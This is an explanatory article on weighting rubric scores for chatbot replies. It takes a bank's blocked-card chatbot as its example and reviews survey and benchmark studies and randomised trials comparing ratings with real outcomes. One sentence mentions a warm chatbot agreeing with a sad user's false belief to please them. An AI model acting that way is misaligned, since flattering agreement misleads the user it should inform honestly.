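Only C meets the bank's minimum of 3 on every dimension, so it is the only option left whatever the weights. Some composites penalize uneven scores without excluding a reply. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It gives B 3.68 and C 3.63, which reduces B's lead from 0.33 to 0.05.

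A minimum score suits failures that nothing else can make up for, such as sending a customer to the wrong menu. It can be too blunt for qualities that matter by degrees, because random variation in scoring may determine whether a reply close to the minimum passes. The bank could ask extra raters to score those close replies. A minimum also can't rank the replies that pass, so the bank may want to apply it first and then rank the remaining replies by a weighted average.

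The third option is to report a profile, meaning all the separate scores with no total. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) scored language models on 69 writing tasks from online retail, such as product descriptions and customer service. Four models had totals between 9.54 and 9.58 out of 10. But GPT-5.6-Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3 for fidelity (9.70 against 9.47), while GLM-5.3 scored higher for content (9.56 against 9.30). A retailer worried about false product claims would want to see the fidelity scores separately.

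A profile is the best format for the people improving the chatbot. It is less suitable for deciding what to release, because whoever decides still weighs the scores in their head, and nobody can check those weights.

### What caregivers said and what predicted their satisfaction

The bank could base its weights on what users value instead of what managers prefer. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (July 2026) shows how this might work. In this survey, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 US caregivers of children to rate chatbot replies about childhood infections.

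The researchers began with more than 20 dimensions from earlier work. They removed those that need medical expertise, such as agreement with clinical guidelines, and those that nobody can judge from one session, such as consistency. They then ran a pilot with 40 caregivers and merged dimensions that correlated strongly and had similar meanings, such as trust and credibility, which left eight dimensions.

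GPT-4o answered 40 questions in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver saw two replies to each of three questions and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on the eight dimensions and on overall satisfaction, for a total of 1,146 evaluations. Before seeing any replies, the caregivers had rated how important each dimension was to them.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each dimension was related to satisfaction with the other seven held constant. The model accounted for some caregivers giving consistently higher or lower ratings than others.

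| Dimension | Importance stated beforehand | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95 to 3.27) |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 (1.69 to 2.73) |
| Accuracy | High | 1.81 (1.38 to 2.36) |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43 to 2.13) |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 (1.19 to 1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Low | 1.48 (1.27 to 1.72) |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14 to 1.86) |
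| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.33) |

An odds ratio of 2.53 means that one more point for usefulness multiplies the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53. If a caregiver had a 50% chance of rating their satisfaction with a reply at least 4, one more point for usefulness would raise that chance to 72%. One more point for comprehensiveness would raise it from 50% to only 51%, and that small effect could easily be due to chance.

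The caregivers' stated priorities were different. More than 80% gave accuracy and credibility high importance, and nearly half gave empathy low importance. They may still have described their priorities correctly, because "accuracy" here means how correct a reply seemed to someone without medical training, and all the replies came from one fairly good model. A survey that included some plainly wrong replies might have found a much stronger effect of accuracy. The intervals for usefulness and accuracy also overlap, so their order is uncertain.

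Comprehensiveness may have dropped out because it overlaps with thoroughness. The researchers define comprehensiveness as the breadth of a reply and thoroughness as its depth, a distinction that many raters could miss. The comments suggest another reason. Of 415 negative comments, 120 complained that a reply was too long or slow to reach the point, and 116 complained that it lacked detail. The second group often wanted specific details, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the chatbot recommended something, so a longer reply without them would not have pleased either group.

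The caregivers disagreed about empathy more than any other dimension. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means everyone gave the same rating, agreement averaged 0.38 for empathy and 0.64 for accuracy. Some caregivers found a warm reply comforting, while others called it "patronizing" or fake, and 18 rejected any display of empathy from an AI. A single positive weight for empathy would hide this split. If its customers are similarly divided, the bank could keep the apology short or let customers choose a tone.

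### When one person gives both scores

The same caregivers scored the dimensions and rated overall satisfaction, so the halo effect could make usefulness seem to predict satisfaction even if usefulness had no effect on it. The statistical model corrects for a caregiver who rates every reply generously, but not for one who likes a particular reply and so rates it higher on everything.

A better test would be to predict each person's satisfaction from other people's dimension scores. About seven caregivers rated each of the 160 replies, so Huang and colleagues could run this test on their existing data. The scores would probably still be associated with satisfaction, because a reply that several people find useful is likely to satisfy another person too, but the association might be weaker.

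Even then, the association would not prove that making replies more useful makes users more satisfied. To test this, the researchers would have to add something useful, such as a list of warning signs, to some replies and compare the ratings.

### How LLM-Rubric predicts each rater's satisfaction

A fixed set of weights assumes that everybody values the same things. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, describe a method, first published in 2024, that predicts each rater's satisfaction separately. It has four steps:

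1. The researchers write nine multiple-choice questions about a conversation with a chatbot. One asks for overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. Four concern the chatbot's sources, and the others ask about naturalness, repetition, conciseness and the number of turns.
2. A language model answers each question separately. The researchers record the probability it gives to every possible answer, for example 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 20% for a 4.
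3. A small neural network takes in the probabilities for all nine questions. Some of its settings apply to every rater and others to one rater only, so it can learn that one person is strict or that another cares a great deal about sources.
4. The network produces new probabilities for the answer that a particular rater would give. The predicted score is their average. For the probabilities in step 2, that would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8.

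The network first learns to predict a rater's answers to all nine questions, and then practises on satisfaction alone.

To train it, the researchers generated 250 conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, with a language model playing both the user and the assistant. Three people from a group of 24 professional annotators rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of answers. For the final test, 13 of the annotators rated 223 of their own conversations with the chatbots. GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, answered the nine questions.

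In the final test, the network's predictions correlated with the raters' satisfaction at 0.35, compared with 0.14 for GPT-3.5's own satisfaction scores. Without the settings for individual raters, the network's correlation fell to 0.20, so personal differences mattered a great deal. Leaving out the question about whether the chatbot cited sources lowered the correlation to 0.08, while leaving out repetition made almost no difference.

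The paper also reports a typical error of 0.42 points, about half the 0.82 that comes from always predicting the average score. The researchers conclude from this that the network explains about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. But an error that small would require a correlation of at least 0.86, so it can't describe the same predictions as the correlation of 0.35, which means that the network explains only about 12% of the variation. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, it is safer to rely on the correlation and regard LLM-Rubric as a clear improvement on a weak judge.

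Hashemi and colleagues also ran a test relevant to the caregiver survey. They gave the network people's actual answers to the other eight questions and removed the settings for individual raters. On the generated conversations, the network's predictions of a rater's satisfaction correlated at 0.48 with the real scores when it used that rater's own answers, and at 0.36 when it used other raters' answers. Some of the difference is legitimate, since a person who finds a reply too long will be less satisfied with it. But the gap shows how much stronger a relationship can look when the same person supplies both sets of scores.

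### Factuality in long answers

A simpler model can also show how much each quality counts. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) used 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had two answers by people and two by ChatGPT, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three crowdworkers rated each answer's factuality and overall acceptability from 0 to 3. They also rated its amount of information and formality from −1 (too little or too casual) to 1 (too much or too formal), with 0 as the ideal.

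The researchers fitted a formula that starts at the top score of 3 and takes off points for each fault:

acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality) ÷ 3 − 0.739 × (distance from the ideal amount) − 0.335 × (distance from the ideal formality)

One answer to a question about why people hate their recorded voice had average ratings of 2.0 for factuality, 0.3 for amount and −0.3 for formality. The formula predicts an acceptability of 3 − 0.68 − 0.22 − 0.10 = 2.0, and the raters gave it 2.3. On held-out answers, predicted and actual acceptability correlated at 0.85.

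Factuality was the best predictor of acceptability. A completely inaccurate answer loses about two points, compared with 0.7 for one with far too little information and 0.3 for one that is far too casual. But the comparison depends on the scales, because factuality has three steps between worst and best. Each step down lowers acceptability by 0.68 points, slightly less than the 0.74 for one step on the amount of information. Like the caregivers, the crowdworkers gave both the separate and the overall ratings.

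The weights helped less when language models supplied the separate scores. With GPT-4's scores, the weighted formula correlated with human acceptability ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.73 for a plain average and 0.70 for GPT-4's single overall score. But on two older collections of human preferences, equal weights were 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than fitted weights.

### Whether learned weights are worth the trouble

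Learned weights do better in more recent work. For *EcomWriteBench* (November 2026), people who work in retail compared pairs of texts. Three LLM judges scored each text on whichever of 37 abilities were relevant to the task, and the researchers looked for weights that gave the preferred text the higher total. They also retrained LLM-Rubric on the same comparisons. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred text for requests not used in training.

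| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One overall score from the judges | 78.5% |
| Separate scores, equal weights | 82.5% |
| Separate scores, one set of learned weights for all tasks | 85.2% |
| LLM-Rubric | 86.3% |
| Separate scores, learned weights for each task | 89.0% |

Combining separate scores with equal weights gained 4 points over using a single overall score, and setting the weights for each task gained another 6.4. Content got the most weight in customer service, style in user reviews, and format in food delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display.

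These percentages are probably a little too high. Liang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all their annotators agreed, so the hardest choices are missing. They also used the test results to choose how similar the weights for related tasks should be. LLM-Rubric was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it to predict ratings, not choices between two texts.

Other studies disagree about how much weights matter. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to compare the criteria two at a time and pick the more important one. The resulting weights predicted people's preferences up to 5.79% better than equal weights. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a more elaborate weighting scheme gained only 0.27 percentage points with one judge and nothing with another. That comparison started from criteria that already had importance weights, which may explain the small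 gain.

Weights can also reflect how reliable each score is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights treat every criterion as equally reliable, although tone and helpfulness are harder for an LLM judge to assess than length or format. Giving an unreliable score less weight reduces the noise in the total. But if the bank cares about tone, it would do better to use more raters than to give tone less weight.

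The bank could start with weights its managers agreed on. It could then show customers a few hundred pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and learn weights from most of the pairs. The bank can keep the managers' simpler weights if the learned ones don't predict the remaining choices any better.

### From satisfaction to solved problems

All of these methods predict how people judge a reply, but the customer with the blocked card wants to pay for something. The bank can measure success in several ways:

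| Measure | Test for the reply about the blocked card |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the customer like the reply? |
| Understanding | Can the customer say why the bank stopped the payment? |
| Correct action | Does the customer confirm the payment only if it was theirs? |
| Solved problem | Does the card work soon afterwards, without a phone call? |

A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the Gemini simplification trial, for instance, readers' confidence rose even on subjects where their comprehension improved only modestly. In the study of warm chatbots, a model that agreed with a sad user's false belief might well have pleased that user. At the bank, a reply could make unblocking a card so quick and pleasant that some customers confirm a payment made by a thief.

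A trial of a nutrition chatbot shows how far ratings and outcomes can diverge. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword the chatbot's standard messages and make them more varied. Twenty crowdworkers compared the old and new messages. They preferred the new ones about 65% of the time and found 72% of them more natural, so the new messages were better by the usual standards of chatbot evaluation.

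The researchers then ran a seven-week randomised trial, which 81 people completed. One group received the standard messages and another received the reworded ones. A third received the reworded messages and could also ask a language model for advice about problems such as eating when stressed. Participants recorded their meals, used the chatbot several times a week and filled in a weekly questionnaire about their mood.

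Neither feature brought consistent benefits for diet, mood or use of the chatbot. The researchers compared every pair of groups on calories and five nutrients. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. The trial found no sign that the better-liked messages helped people eat better, though with fewer than 30 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit.

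Many studies don't measure outcomes of this kind. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 adults to join a study of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specially designed versions were more likely to say they felt prepared. But they answered right after the chat, so the survey couldn't measure whether they asked better questions at the appointment or got better care.

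*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) more clearly separates users' opinions of a chatbot from its effect on their distress. It also includes a control group and follows people up after seven days. Users rated the chatbot and the control group's app almost equally easy to use (6.51 and 6.37 out of 7), but were much more willing to recommend the chatbot (7.92 against 5.80 out of 10). So even two opinions about the same experience can give different impressions of how well a system works.

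To run its own study, the bank would need to randomly assign customers to two versions of the chatbot. Otherwise, a version that happened to get easier questions would seem to solve more problems. The bank should also decide in advance what counts as solved, such as a successful card payment within 24 hours and no phone call. It should include customers who abandon the chat, because those who stay to the end are more likely to have got what they needed. It should record harm separately, including cards unblocked after a fraudulent payment.

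Such a study has to be fairly large. If one version solves 70% of problems and the other 75%, the bank would need about 1,250 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a busy chatbot may serve that many in a few days, and the bank's records would supply most of the results.

To test the rubric as well, the panel should score a random sample of the replies without knowing whether the customers' problems were solved. The bank can then check whether, for the same kind of problem, replies with higher scores solved it more often. If user-friendliness predicts success and professionalism doesn't, the bank has a good reason to give user-friendliness more weight. It may still want a minimum score for professionalism, because it can lose a customer by joking about their money, even if the reply gets their card working again.
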